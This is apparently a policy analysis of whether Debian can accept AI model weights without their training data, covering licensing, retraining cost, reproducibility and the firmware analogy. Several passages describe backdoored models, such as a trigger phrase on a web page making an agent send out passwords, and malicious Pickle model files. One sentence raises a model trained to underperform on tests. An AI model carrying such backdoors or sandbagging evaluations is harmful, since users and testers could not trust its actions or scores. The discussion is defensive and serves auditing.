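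Memorised text in a language model works similarly. A model that recites a page of a novel word for word almost certainly learned from a copy of that page. Failure to recite it doesn't show that the page was absent from the data, because the researcher may not have found the right prompt. A researcher with the data can give the model the beginning of each document and compare its output with the real continuation, but without the data they have to guess which documents to try. Zhou was therefore wrong to call it impossible to study whether a model used GPL-licensed code, since reciting such code is strong evidence that the model was trained on it. But a project like Debian would want assurance that the data contained nothing with an unsuitable licence, and the weights can't provide that.

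Test questions that leak into the training data cause the same problem, because a model may then score well by remembering the answers. Stoltz and colleagues list this leakage among three main problems with testing language models. Raje and colleagues guarded against it by filtering their training datasets for any run of 13 words or word pieces that also appeared in their tests. They couldn't do this for the data used to train Qwen3 and MiMo because they didn't have it. If Qwen3 had memorised some answers, part of the drop in its mathematics scores might come from forgotten answers rather than lost skill. Raje and colleagues could therefore convert the model using only its weights, but couldn't tell exactly how much skill it lost in the conversion.

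### Tampering and removal

The spam filter is simple enough that people can detect some tampering by reading its weights. The words in a spammer's planted phrase, for example, would probably have strongly negative weights, so the technician could sort the list and see nonsense words at the bottom, next to ordinary words from doctors' letters. Nobody can read a neural network this way, so testers have to try many inputs and look for strange behaviour. They may miss a back door that responds only to an input they never think of.

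As Allbery argued, the training data make planted material easier to find and let people retrain without it, although such material can look ordinary even in the data. Fine-tuning may suppress the unwanted behaviour, but someone who has only the weights can't be sure it is gone.

The same difficulty arises when the material is there by accident, such as a patient's letter that should never have been in the training data. Removing its influence from a finished model is called unlearning. A successful result would behave like a model that had never seen the letter. Suppose the letter used the word "prize" twice, and the filter wrongly blocked it during training. The training rule then lowered the weight of "prize":

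0.1 × (0 − 1) × 2 = −0.2

A technician who has the letter and knows about this mistake can add the 0.2 back. But the result won't be the filter that training without the letter would have produced. If "prize" had kept its higher weight, the filter would have judged some later emails differently and made different corrections, which would have affected further corrections. The reliable way to get the right weights is to train again on the other 49,999 emails.

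Retraining a large model may be so expensive that even the developer prefers an approximation. Other people can check that the model no longer recites the letter, but to check how closely it resembles a retrained model, somebody has to train one, which requires the data. This supports Zhou's argument about deleting copyrighted works. It is better to remove something from the data than from the trained model, provided that someone can afford to retrain.

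### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing data

Moonshot AI removed security-related data from two stages of training for K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, but kept general programming tasks. It had found that the model became steadily better at attacking software as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company gave two causes. The general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, contained security-related material, and the later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, included a set of security tasks.

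The company then compared the released model with a version trained on the uncut data. Each had up to three attempts to exploit real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The version trained on the uncut data succeeded in 90.5% of the tasks and the released model in 81%. Although removing the data lowered the success rate, the released model still did far better than the older K3, which succeeded in 33.3%. General programming skill may be enough for many of these attacks. If so, even a developer with all the data can't remove an ability just by deleting the documents that most obviously teach it.

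TechNode reported in November that Moonshot had released the weights, so other people can now test how well K3.1 Pro attacks software. They can't inspect the training data to check whether the security material is gone. They also can't measure what removing it achieved, because Moonshot released the filtered model and not the version that scored 90.5%, which they would need for comparison. A low score on their tests could mean that the filter worked, that Moonshot had trained the model to do badly on such tasks, or that the testers hadn't brought out its full ability.

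With the data, people could at least search it for material that should not be there. They would still have to trust that Moonshot had really used that data, unless they could afford to train a model of nearly 3 trillion weights.

K3.1 Pro is also an awkward case for Hartman's option. Moonshot started from an existing model, as Hartman would expect, but made this change by choosing different data. The public can fine-tune K3.1 Pro but can't undo the filter, tighten it or apply the same method to other material. If Debian judged the model by what its makers do, it would have to decide whether the data were a better form for making changes that Moonshot had not released.

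## Whether a model with free training data can be built and rebuilt

In Appendix D of the 2025 proposal, Zhou conceded that almost no useful model would meet a rule requiring the training data. How serious this is depends on whether people can train a good model on data that Debian could distribute, and whether anyone could afford to retrain it as a check.

### Models trained on free text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether free text is enough to train a good language model. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and program code. They took only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This excluded text under Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or changed versions. Those restrictions would also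 break Debian's guidelines.

The team then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, the first on one trillion tokens and the second on two trillion. The model card, *Comma v0.1-2T*, compares the second with three models of about the same size and amount of training, whose training data was not limited to free text.

| Model | Exam questions (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average of 11 tests |
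|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo Twin | 28.2 | 73.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Comma | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |

Comma beat Llama 2 on average but was nine points behind the next model on everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, hobby pages or sports reports, presumably because people seldom release them under a free licence.

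The competing models in the table date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. Training Comma for longer might not close the gap, because free text is scarce. Even to reach two trillion tokens, the team had to use some sources up to 16 times.

To compare the text itself, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. A cleaned-up Common Pile gave better results than three other free collections on every test. FineWeb, a large set of web pages that mostly have no free licence, gave the best results on most tests, though the Common Pile did better on scientific and exam questions. So limiting a model to free text makes it somewhat worse on most tests, even when the amount of text is the same.

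Other groups have built free collections in more languages. For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled about two trillion tokens, with at least ten billion in each of nine languages. They found that two small models trained on this text did about as well as others of their size. Common Corpus was one of the three collections that did worse than the Common Pile, but those tests were in English, and Common Corpus has much less English text than the Common Pile.

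Newer collections are smaller. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch collection with 36 billion tokens of Dutch and about 487 billion of English, German, Danish and code. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 and three models trained on them from scratch. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained only on the Common Pile. In the paper's comparison, TinyComma scored best among the open models of its size, but below Comma and models trained with less regard for copyright. Nobody seems to have trained a rival to the leading open-weight models of late 2026 on free text alone.

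### Whether the licences are right

If someone uploads another writer's novel without permission and adds a Creative Commons notice, the notice is not valid. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering", and because of it they left out several sources, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers whose licence information they consider unreliable. Common Corpus, by Langlais and colleagues, does use OpenAlex. They record a licence for the "vast majority" of their text, but Debian would also need to know the licences for the rest.

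Kandpal and colleagues searched web pages for Creative Commons notices, but got many false matches, such as pages that only credited a free photograph. They then checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept only those that put all their content under a Creative Commons licence. They still say on the model card that they cannot guarantee that all of Comma's training text was free.

Debian has no guarantee that every file in an ordinary program is correctly licensed either. If somebody finds a wrongly licensed file in a package, a developer can delete it and rebuild the package. A wrongly licensed book in Comma's training text would be harder to fix, because properly removing its influence means retraining the model.

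The Common Pile includes books published before 1929, which are in the public domain in the United States but can still be under copyright elsewhere. A 1928 novel whose author died in 1960, for example, stays under copyright until the end of 2030 in most of Europe, where Debian has mirrors. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), the groups behind both large collections found it slow to establish what was in the public domain in different countries because they had to investigate case by case.

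Debian's reviewers normally approve a licence once and then accept any work under it, as Zacchiroli pointed out. For material with no licence, they would have to decide each case separately, which takes far more work as the number of cases grows. *Wieszcz-XIX* makes this easier because its table gives the basis of the rights in each document. The cleaned collection contains 294,369 documents, so a reviewer could check a sample but hardly every row.

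A strict reviewer might also ask about the tokenizer. Kandpal and colleagues trained a new one for Comma on their own free text so that every part of the model would have free origins. TinyComma was also trained on free text, but it uses the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 3, and Meta does not publish its data.

### Published data without free licences

Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo models but has not limited that data to free text. Its latest release, on 30 November 2026, was Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest matches strong open models of similar size after training on fewer tokens than most of them. Ai2 published the data, the training code and intermediate checkpoints.

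Some organisations find models like Olmo useful, although RedMonk left Olmo out of its survey as uncompetitive. In November 2026, Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* reported that Nextcloud had chosen Olmo 3, a model from November 2025, for AI that organisations run themselves. Nextcloud makes collaboration software that Germany's federal government uses.

However, publishing a text does not license it. Dolma, the dataset behind earlier Olmo models, and FineWeb are both released under the ODC-By licence. Kandpal and colleagues explain that this licence covers the collection but not the documents in it. Similarly, the editor of a poetry anthology could license the selection and order of the poems but not the poems themselves. Anyone can search Dolma for planted or private material, which meets Allbery's wish for source that people can audit. But Debian could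 not put Dolma's web pages in main without their authors' permission.

The Swiss model Apertus (2025) comes somewhat closer because its makers left out websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, but a website owner who has not objected has not thereby granted a licence. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives each record a copyright risk score and drops records that score above a threshold. Some of its data also came under an NVIDIA agreement that restricts its use. Guideline 2 requires source that Debian can pass on, and a low risk score does not give Debian that permission, though it may be enough for a company deciding what to train on.

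Kandpal and colleagues avoided using a better model to write the missing text because it is unclear whether anyone can put a free licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

### Where to keep the data

Gerardo concluded that if training data are source, Debian must host them itself before the package can enter main. Gerardo suggested putting the data in a special section of the archive that mirror operators could choose not to copy. The Common Pile might compress to about three terabytes, which is on the scale of Debian's whole archive. The largest single package is one gigabyte.

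Mahinovs preferred that the package link to a fixed copy of the data kept by an organisation such as Common Crawl, which archives the web. Separate commands would let anyone download the data and retrain the model, and an automatic test would check that the file was still there and had not changed in size. A checksum would be safer, since someone could replace the file with another of the same size.

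Linking to a dataset is risky because datasets disappear. Langlais and colleagues list several that did, including Books3, a collection of books that came down after a copyright complaint, and MATH, a widely used set of test problems. The image dataset LAION went offline because it contained images of child abuse, and returned after a clean-up. A properly licensed dataset is less likely to attract a copyright complaint, but its host can still run out of money. Debian keeps its own copies of source code partly to avoid depending on anyone else's website.

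### The cost of training again

Allbery pointed out that if Debian does not repeat the training, "we don't really know if we have the real sources". For a language model, a common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The first and main stage of TinyComma's training used 156 billion tokens:

6 × 1.8 billion × 156 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations

Suppose an Nvidia H100, a chip made for such work, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and costs three dollars an hour to rent. The job would take about 1,170 hours on one chip, or six days on eight, and cost about 3,500 dollars. A server without a graphics chip might perform 10¹² operations a second and would need 53 years.

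Training the spam filter takes very little computation by comparison. If each of its 50,000 emails has 200 words and the training code goes through them 20 times, it processes 200 million words, which takes an ordinary computer seconds or minutes.

| | Spam filter | TinyComma, first stage | Comma, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | about 100 megabytes | about 620 gigabytes | up to 8 terabytes before filtering |
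| Time on eight H100s | not needed | 6 days | 10 months |
| Rental cost | none | $3,500 | $175,000 |
| Time on a server without a graphics chip | seconds or minutes | 53 years | about 2,700 years |

These estimates cover one successful run and leave out failed attempts, staff time and text preparation. They also assume the rented chips are always busy.

Debian's build machines are not equipped for the larger jobs. In 2019, Paul Wise did not think any of them had graphics chips, and suggested that several free software communities retrain models together. In 2025, Thomas Goirand argued that machines with eight H100s "aren't completely out of reach" if Debian found sponsors or raised money from the public. That is realistic for TinyComma but optimistic for Comma, given the figures above.

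How often Debian would retrain a model matters as much as the price of one run. Zacchiroli, who favoured Zhou's proposal at the time, set out three possibilities in *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?* (2025). Retraining at every package build would be expensive and would need special machines. Never retraining reminded Zacchiroli of the attack on XZ Utils, a compression program whose official release was found in 2024 to contain a hidden back door. The compromise was to retrain occasionally, perhaps once per Debian release, as developers sometimes rebuild a compiler from scratch. For TinyComma, that would cost about 3,500 dollars about every two years.

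Small neural networks avoid most of these problems. The one in the backgammon program gnubg takes up less than a megabyte, and the training data, which Zacchiroli found online, take up about 80 megabytes, so everything would fit in the source package. But the training code is written for Python 2, an obsolete version of the language, and the data have no licence. Allbery thought that records of games are probably facts that nobody can copyright, though a player's comments on the moves might be copyrightable. Urlichs added that some countries protect databases of facts.

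Debian has a small but complete example of training a model on free data. It distributes Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes under the MIT licence, which Zhou packaged so that automatic tests could train a small image network on it. An ordinary processor can do this quickly. The network has little use except as a test, but it shows that Debian can carry out the whole process with what is already in its archive.

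### Why two training runs differ

If Debian trained a published model again, the new weights would probably not match the old ones, because training programs usually shuffle their examples and the order affects the resulting weights. For example, a spam filter might start with b and all its weights at zero and be trained on two messages, a spam message that reads "free prize" and a genuine one that reads "prize meeting".

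If the spam comes first, the filter misses it, and the correction raises "free" and "prize" to 0.1. The genuine message then scores 0.1, so the filter wrongly blocks it. The next correction lowers "prize" to zero and "meeting" to −0.1. If the genuine message comes first, it scores zero and passes, so nothing changes until the filter misses the spam.

| First message | free | prize | meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
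| Spam | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Genuine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

An author can make a program's random choices repeatable by publishing the seed, the number from which the program generates them, along with the exact data and code. Rounding is harder to control. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics chips add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that can vary from run to run, so their totals can differ slightly, and these differences grow over weeks of training.

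Researchers have made progress on both problems. Hatta reports that Chen and colleagues recorded a program's random choices, replaced the routines that varied, and reproduced seven models exactly. With care, people can now get repeatable results on one type of chip with one version of the software, but the results can differ on other chips or versions. Debian releases a new version about every two years, so a check that worked on one release might fail on the next.

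Work on running finished models has also made exact reproduction more practical. The company Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs, but the model ran about 60% more slowly. The SGLang project cut the slowdown to about 34% and then helped make reinforcement learning fully reproducible. Hatta concludes that exact reproduction is a solvable engineering problem, but considers it an unreasonable demand for a model with a trillion weights.

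Hatta suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders repeat only parts of a training run. Ai2's checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, could make this practical for Olmicro. A volunteer could take one checkpoint, train it on the published data to the point where the next was saved, and compare the result with that next checkpoint. A match would show that this part of the training used the published data, though someone could still have tampered with another part.

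Debian could also accept a rebuilt model that behaves like the original, as Glaser's text would. This is fine for catching an honest mistake, such as a missing dataset, but less helpful against a back door, which ordinary tests can easily miss. Urlichs was willing to trust the publisher of a backgammon network, but asked how anyone could be sure that a language model for home automation had no secret phrase that unlocked the house.

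### Training code that needs CUDA

Much training code runs only with CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for calculations on its graphics chips. Zhou raised this problem in 2018, when nearly all deep-learning researchers used CUDA. Debian offers CUDA in non-free, so a free program that depends on it belongs in contrib. The LWN commenter geofft asked whether a model could enter main if people needed CUDA to train it but not to use it.

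If a model needs CUDA, which is proprietary, for training, it could not go in main if Debian trained it every time it built the package, because packages in main must build without anything from outside main. If Debian shipped finished weights and retrained them only occasionally, the package would build without CUDA. But Debian puts a free program in contrib if only a proprietary compiler can build it, and it would be hard to justify treating a model more leniently.

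Authors can avoid depending on CUDA by using other hardware. Kandpal and colleagues did the larger Comma training run on 512 AMD chips. AMD's counterpart to CUDA, ROCm, is largely free software, and Debian accepted an updated part of it into its development version in February 2025. Debian's deep learning team also has some AMD chips. But AMD chips usually need proprietary firmware, and somebody has to adapt any training code written only for CUDA.

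### Replies to Appendix D

Because free models were scarce, Zhou proposed packaging tools that let people download other models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The proposal came in a discussion with Christian Kastner, who needed a model for testing software. Zhou estimated that hosting even a selection of the best language models might mean more than a terabyte of updates every month, and doubted that sponsors would pay for a slower copy of a free service.

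Kastner also worried that even with free data and code, rebuilding a fairly trivial language model would take dozens of hours on a graphics chip. Kastner could imagine an exception to the rebuilding requirement but doubted that Debian would, or should, allow it, and preferred to ask cloud companies for free computing time.

Charles Plessy was more hopeful about the models already in Debian 13. Plessy saw the cost and difficulty of hosting the data as one main argument against Zhou's proposal, but thought the free software community could solve that problem if it really cared. Plessy also wanted to compare the environmental impact of retraining all those models once or a few times with that of an entire Debian release, including its many test builds and a couple of conferences. Nobody in the discussion seems to have made the comparison. For anything the size of gnubg, retraining would surely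 have the smaller impact.

Allbery would not have missed large language models, but thought a strict rule might throw out "some babies in that bathwater". Some older kinds of machine learning are useful, and their training data have quite different copyright problems. The evidence since then mostly supports this distinction. Zhou's admission still holds for the best chatbots, whose makers use far more text than anyone has found under free licences. But it is too pessimistic for small networks, where a developer might only need to update some old code and get a licence for a few megabytes of data.

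That work takes time, and Plessy noted that an exemption for a few years or releases would be easy to write. It could cover every model or only those already in Debian 13, and it would give maintainers a chance to find the data before their models were removed from main.

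## Whether the firmware exception carries over to weights

Until free replacements exist, Debian could make an exception for models whose training data are missing. The Social Contract has one such exception, for non-free firmware on the official installation media. Only some of the developers' reasons for accepting firmware apply to model weights.

### Who can't do without the weights

The Policy Manual reserves the non-free-firmware area for firmware that users need to "initialize, use or keep updated" their hardware. A new laptop may have no usable display without its firmware, but it works without a language model. If the hospital's technician deletes the spam filter, the staff get more spam, but their computers still start and their mail still arrives. For most models, this difference is enough to reject the comparison with firmware.

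Accessibility software is a closer case. Someone who can't use their hands might control the mouse pointer with the face-tracking tool that Clint Adams described. Without the tool's model, that person's computer is about as useless as a laptop without a display. McIntyre's *Firmware* (2022) based its argument for the firmware exception partly on a similar need, that of blind users who couldn't hear the installer.

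But everyone who owns a certain Wi-Fi card needs the same firmware, whereas there are often several ways to meet a disabled person's need. For example, eSpeak NG, a free program, can read text aloud to a blind user. It produces speech from rules, without a trained network, though the voice sounds mechanical. Supporters of an exception would have to show, for each model, that nothing free meets the need.

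Fedora's test of necessity is broader than Debian's. Under Fedora's *License Approval*, firmware can be necessary either to start the system on a device or "for the functionality of open source code" that Fedora includes, where no other reliable mechanism exists. A free speech-recognition program doesn't work without weights, so its weights might pass this test. An older page, *Software Types*, extends the firmware rule to game data. Doom's engine is open source but needs level files, and Fedora accepted freely distributable ones if they met the requirements for firmware.

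That is a precedent for treating data like firmware. But anyone can write a free program that needs a proprietary file, so allowing files on that basis could let in nearly anything. Debian's exception is narrower because it depends on hardware that people already own.

### What weights can do to a computer

Grohne compared weights with firmware partly because firmware usually runs on a separate chip, and weights are "somewhat sandboxed". Microcode is an exception, since it counts as firmware but runs on the main processor. A separate chip also isn't much of a sandbox. A Wi-Fi card handles all the Wi-Fi traffic, and many devices can read and write the computer's main memory unless the operating system stops them. Weights look safer than firmware on this point because they only supply numbers for a calculation, and if the program doing the calculation is free, anyone can read what it does with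 them.

However, some model files contain more than weights. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning models for malicious code, distinguishes data-based formats, which hold only what a fixed scheme allows, from code-based formats, which contain instructions for rebuilding the model. Pickle, from the programming language Python, is a common code-based format. If the spam filter's author saves the list of words and weights as a Pickle file, Python follows the instructions inside when the hospital opens it. Those instructions should only make a table and enter a weight for "prize", but a malicious author can add one that deletes the hospital's files, and Python will carry it out before the filter scores any messages.

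*PickleBall* (2025) reports that people have found numerous malicious Pickle models on Hugging Face. The paper also describes safetensors, a safer format that Hugging Face released in 2022. Safetensors stores only the values of the weights, and outside auditors have examined it.

PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, is in Debian's main area. The PyTorch *Security Policy* in Debian's package of version 2.6.0 contradicts Grohne: "Pytorch models are programs", and running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. PyTorch has a restricted mode that is supposed to load only the weights from a Pickle file, and the policy calls it "secure to our knowledge". Researchers have broken it at least twice. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records a way to run commands through it. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another attack, in which a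 file can corrupt the computer's memory, for example by declaring a different amount of data than it contains. PyTorch fixed that flaw in version 2.10.0, so the mode was not secure in 2.6.0.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that safer formats "merely shift the trust problem", because the code for the model's architecture has to come from somewhere else and may itself be malicious. Debian could address this by requiring that code to be in main, with its source. Grohne's claim is therefore sound if Debian accepts only files that can hold nothing but data, and if a free program reads them. That program may still have bugs, but Debian's developers can fix them.

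### Models that act as agents

The file format gives much less protection if a program carries out what the model writes. A spam filter produces a score, but a coding agent asks a language model what to do next and then edits files or runs commands. In February 2026 Lucas Nussbaum gave Debian's developers the example of the open source agent Mistral Vibe with the open-weight model Devstral 2, which people could run on their own machines. Even if the agent's code is entirely free and the weights are in the safest format, the weights still determine which commands the agent runs. If somebody had planted a back door in such a model, a phrase on a web page might be enough to make the agent send out the user's passwords.

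The limits then come from the permissions the user gives the agent. PyTorch advises granting only those that are "strictly required". For instance, a technician could let the agent change files in one folder and deny it network access.

A model can also do damage through people who trust its output. In *Back to basics*, LWN editor jzb (2025) suggested that someone could train a speech model not to transcribe certain words, or a coding model to write programs with security holes. A reader, excors, replied that coding models are already dangerous without a back door. In one study, about 20% of the packages that generated code referred to did not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of the invented names and wait for people to install it.

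Firmware does roughly the same job on every computer with the right device. But the risk from a language model's weights depends on the program that uses them, and Debian can't know which program a user will choose. An exception based on Grohne's argument would be fairly safe for a spam filter or an image classifier. For a general language model, Debian could vouch only for how the file loads.

### Changing the blob, and permission to change it

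Changing a device's firmware without source means altering machine code, and many devices reject any version that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature. Weights are much easier to change, as the experiments with fine-tuning and new tokenizers showed. On LWN, kleptog wrote that the "fundamental difference" is that people can only execute a binary program but can use weights to create new models.

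Zacchiroli complained that a strict rule would hurt people who are content with fine-tuning, because they would no longer find everything they need in Debian's archive. Allbery answered that Zacchiroli's points, including this one, would equally justify moving non-free-firmware into main, if not all of non-free. That is true of the points about convenience and security, but Allbery's comparison is weaker for fine-tuning, because hardly anyone wants to make a new Wi-Fi blob from an existing one. The point about fine-tuning doesn't show that weights are source, but it is a reason to treat them better than firmware.

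Firmware and weights can also differ in their licences. The Policy Manual accepts "restrictions on modification" in the firmware area. Fedora, for example, allows firmware licences to forbid modification and reverse engineering, and to limit use to particular hardware. DeepSeek V4 Pro's MIT licence has none of these restrictions. An exception for weights could therefore waive only the source requirement and still require a free licence, as Debian's winning texts on kernel firmware did in 2006 and 2008. EXAONE 4.0's licence would not meet that condition.

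Fedora classifies weights as content rather than firmware, listing "checkpoints or comparable machine learning model files" along with pictures and sound recordings. A content licence may forbid modification or withhold patent rights, but must otherwise be free. Fedora calls such classifications pragmatic, because free software sometimes needs other material to be fully useful. It is also more willing to classify material as content if copyright in that kind of material is doubtful or "thin", which may well be true of weights.

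This rule is simpler than a firmware exception, and Fedora needs no special area for it. But people use a model to accomplish a task, as jzb objected, so a model is more like a program than a picture is. The rule could also allow a licence that forbids fine-tuning, even though the ability to fine-tune is the main advantage that weights have over firmware. Debian would have trouble copying the rule because its guidelines apply to every component of the system, including the pictures.

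### Whether something freer can take its place

A Wi-Fi card needs firmware written for its chip. McIntyre mentions a small set of free firmware in Debian's main archive. For most devices, though, somebody would have to write a replacement without the manufacturer's help, and the device might not load it. If no free firmware works, the owner has to buy a different card.

Weights are easier to replace than firmware. The hospital's scoring program can read any list of words and weights, so the hospital could switch to a freely trained list and still have a working filter, even if it caught somewhat less spam. The case for an exception is therefore weaker for weights than for firmware. Among weights, the case is stronger for large language models than for spam filters, because the free substitutes for large language models are much worse.

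If this shortage is temporary, as Zhou's appendix suggested, the exception should be too. Mouette's failed proposal on kernel firmware had a limit of this kind, and a similar rule could end the exception for a model once a free one was good enough. "Good enough" is harder to define for a spam filter than for Wi-Fi firmware, because people can agree on whether a card connects but differ about how much spam they will tolerate.

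### What is hidden, and from whom

A manufacturer's engineers can read the source of their firmware, and the device's owner can't. With weights, the line between insiders and outsiders is less clear, because even the people who trained a large network can't read its weights. But they do have the training data and their own records. If the hospital's filter keeps blocking letters about a certain drug, its author can search the 50,000 emails for the drug's name and perhaps find the cause, while the hospital can only guess. The comparison is strongest here, since in both cases the supplier keeps the material that would help explain a fault.

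It fits less well if the author has deleted the emails. Then the author is guessing too, and could not release the source even if they later wanted to. Debian could still refuse to call the weights free, as Allbery wanted, but pressuring the author would achieve nothing.

Weights may also contain hidden information about people who are neither the developer nor the user. PyTorch warns that others may be able to recover training data from a model's weights, especially if the model has learned its examples too closely. A hospital that shared a language model trained on its letters might unknowingly disclose a patient's letter. Firmware has no obvious equivalent, so weights call for more caution in this respect. But developers who withhold training data deserve more sympathy, because protecting patients is a respectable reason to do so, whereas a manufacturer that keeps a Wi-Fi driver secret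 is usually protecting itself.

### Models inside firmware

Some models may already benefit from the exception, because a firmware blob can contain a model. Allbery and Josefsson raised this as an objection to Glaser's proposed ban on models in non-free-firmware, since nobody can check a blob for models without its source. Josefsson added that taking a blob apart may be illegal.

Glaser tried to preserve the distinction by accepting such a model if it came as part of the firmware and if programs in main or contrib used it only through the device. For example, a camera that recognises faces would be acceptable if other software used only the normal camera functions.

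Josefsson doubted that this would work. Processors may soon require a proprietary blob to start, and that blob might include a small language model. Every program in main would then depend on a chip whose firmware contained a model, and no one could say which programs were "using" it. Glaser still thought the camera example was clear enough, but decided that the distinction wasn't worth the trouble and suggested leaving firmware to "its usual rules".

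The usual rules can treat a company better for releasing a model in a less open form. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model on photographs it won't release. If it puts the model in a camera's firmware, Debian can ship it on the official media. If it publishes the same weights as a separate file, under a free licence, so that people can inspect and fine-tune them, a strict reading of guideline 2 keeps them out. A supporter of the strict reading could reply that Debian calls both versions non-free and that only the camera's owner needs the file to use a device. That is consistent, but it still rewards the company for putting the model in firmware.

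AI models can be hidden in files other than firmware. On LWN, pabs linked to a font that is also an AI model. Debian can at least open and examine a font, which it can't do with most firmware.

### The 2022 conditions applied to weights

An equivalent exception would have to adapt each of the conditions that the developers attached to firmware in 2022.

| Condition for firmware | Equivalent for weights |
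|---|---|
| A separate area, and nothing else non-free on the media | An area only for weights, in formats that can't contain code, with the programs that use them in main |
| On by default only where the hardware needs it | On only if a user needs a particular function and no free model provides it |
| A way to switch it off at startup, where possible | A switch for all such models, plus a choice for each program |
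| A notice of what the installer loaded, saved on the system | A list of models, their licences, the programs that use them and what is known of their data |
| Security updates and important fixes | New weights when the developer supplies them, or a repair by fine-tuning |
| Inclusion on official media | Inclusion of small models that someone needs during or just after installation |

Automatic detection is the hardest part of the firmware exception to reproduce for weights. According to Debian's *Devices Requiring Firmware*, the installer works out which firmware files a computer needs from the kernel's log and the devices' identification codes. Neither shows whether the user can use a mouse, so the installer would have to ask, or wait for the user to choose a speech or face-tracking option.

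After installation, a program could request its model through Debian's package system, but packages in main may not normally require or recommend anything outside main. The Debian Policy Manual allows them to list an outside package as a non-default alternative to one in main. A mail program could recommend a modest filter trained on free messages and list the better, non-free filter as the alternative. If somebody trained the modest filter, this would give Hartman part of what he wanted without changing the rules.

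The off switch should work better for weights than it does for firmware. According to the Debian Wiki, users can disable firmware by adding "firmware=never" to the installer's startup options, but this can leave a laptop without Wi-Fi. Switching off every model would rarely stop a computer from starting. The notice would be less reliable for weights, because it could list those packaged by Debian but not a model inside a blob.

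Updates would be harder. A new weights file might fix one fault but change how the filter classifies thousands of other messages, and Debian's security team could not identify those changes by comparing the files. The team has the same problem with firmware, but with weights it could at least try fine-tuning the model if the developer stopped maintaining it.

Space on the installation media is limited. In 2023 Petter Reinholdtsen asked about packaging Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, whose small, medium and large versions took up 462 MiB, 1.5 GiB and 2.9 GiB. The large one would fill about two thirds of an ordinary DVD. Debian already leaves firmware out of the files that start the installer over a network, because the firmware takes up too much space. The spam filter is small enough to fit almost anywhere, but it isn't needed to install Debian.

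Putting weights on official media would also mean amending the Social Contract again. Debian now refers to "hardware that requires such firmware", and it would have to specify who or what requires the weights. The most convincing answer is a person who could not otherwise operate the computer, and few models would qualify on that basis.

If Debian accepted a model under these conditions, users would know that Debian had permission to distribute it, that a free program could run it, and that the file contained no code. They would not know whether the developer had obtained the training data lawfully, whether the model had a back door, or whether it was safe to use in an agent. The model would still not be free. Someone outside Debian choosing between open-weight models would learn little from the exception itself, because it is a rule about what Debian tolerates. Most of the useful information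 would come from the added requirements on the licence and the file format, which are not in Debian's firmware rules.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

The comparison between firmware and weights works best for the missing source. Both are files that a largely free system can use, and the supplier often has material that would help people understand them. Both leave users dependent on the supplier for some repairs. The sandbox argument also applies to both, and is even stronger for weights, as long as the format is safe and no program acts on the model's output unchecked.

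Unlike firmware, weights are not a necessity, except for a few accessibility tools, and one set is relatively easy to replace with another. Since necessity was the main reason for putting firmware on the official media, most weights have no good claim to a place there. Weights compare better on modifiability and licensing, because people can lawfully adapt many models in ways that firmware doesn't allow. That is an argument for Grohne's separate area, with stricter entry rules than firmware has, so that a user could install DeepSeek V4 Pro without also enabling software that nobody may change.

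## Whether the guidelines give consistent verdicts

Debian's developers don't always agree on which models fail its guidelines and would therefore need an exception. The best evidence is that several trained networks have been in main for years without their training data, while reviewers have been stricter with at least one newer package.

### Networks already in main

The backgammon program gnubg has been in Debian since 2001. The package contains the finished weights of its neural network, but the training data and training code are elsewhere. In the SFSCON talk, Pappacoda said that "nobody cared" about those weights for more than 20 years.

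In 2018 Allbery, who then maintained the gnubg package, argued that the weights were the preferred form for modification. As far as Allbery knew, gnubg's developers had no dataset that users lacked. They would improve the network the same way any user could, by training the existing weights further or starting again with a new network.

In April 2025 Allbery wrote that gnubg's weights had no source under Zhou's definition, and suspected that none existed. But Zacchiroli had already found the data and the training program, partly through links sent by private email. He couldn't get the training to run, but thought gnubg might be able to stay in main under Zhou's rule with significant work.

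Allbery's two statements are compatible because they use different definitions of source. But the first depended on what gnubg's developers had kept, and Allbery seems to have been wrong about that despite knowing the package well. Allbery's experience maintaining gnubg still supports the view that weights can be source, because Allbery often patched its ordinary code but never considered changing the training data.

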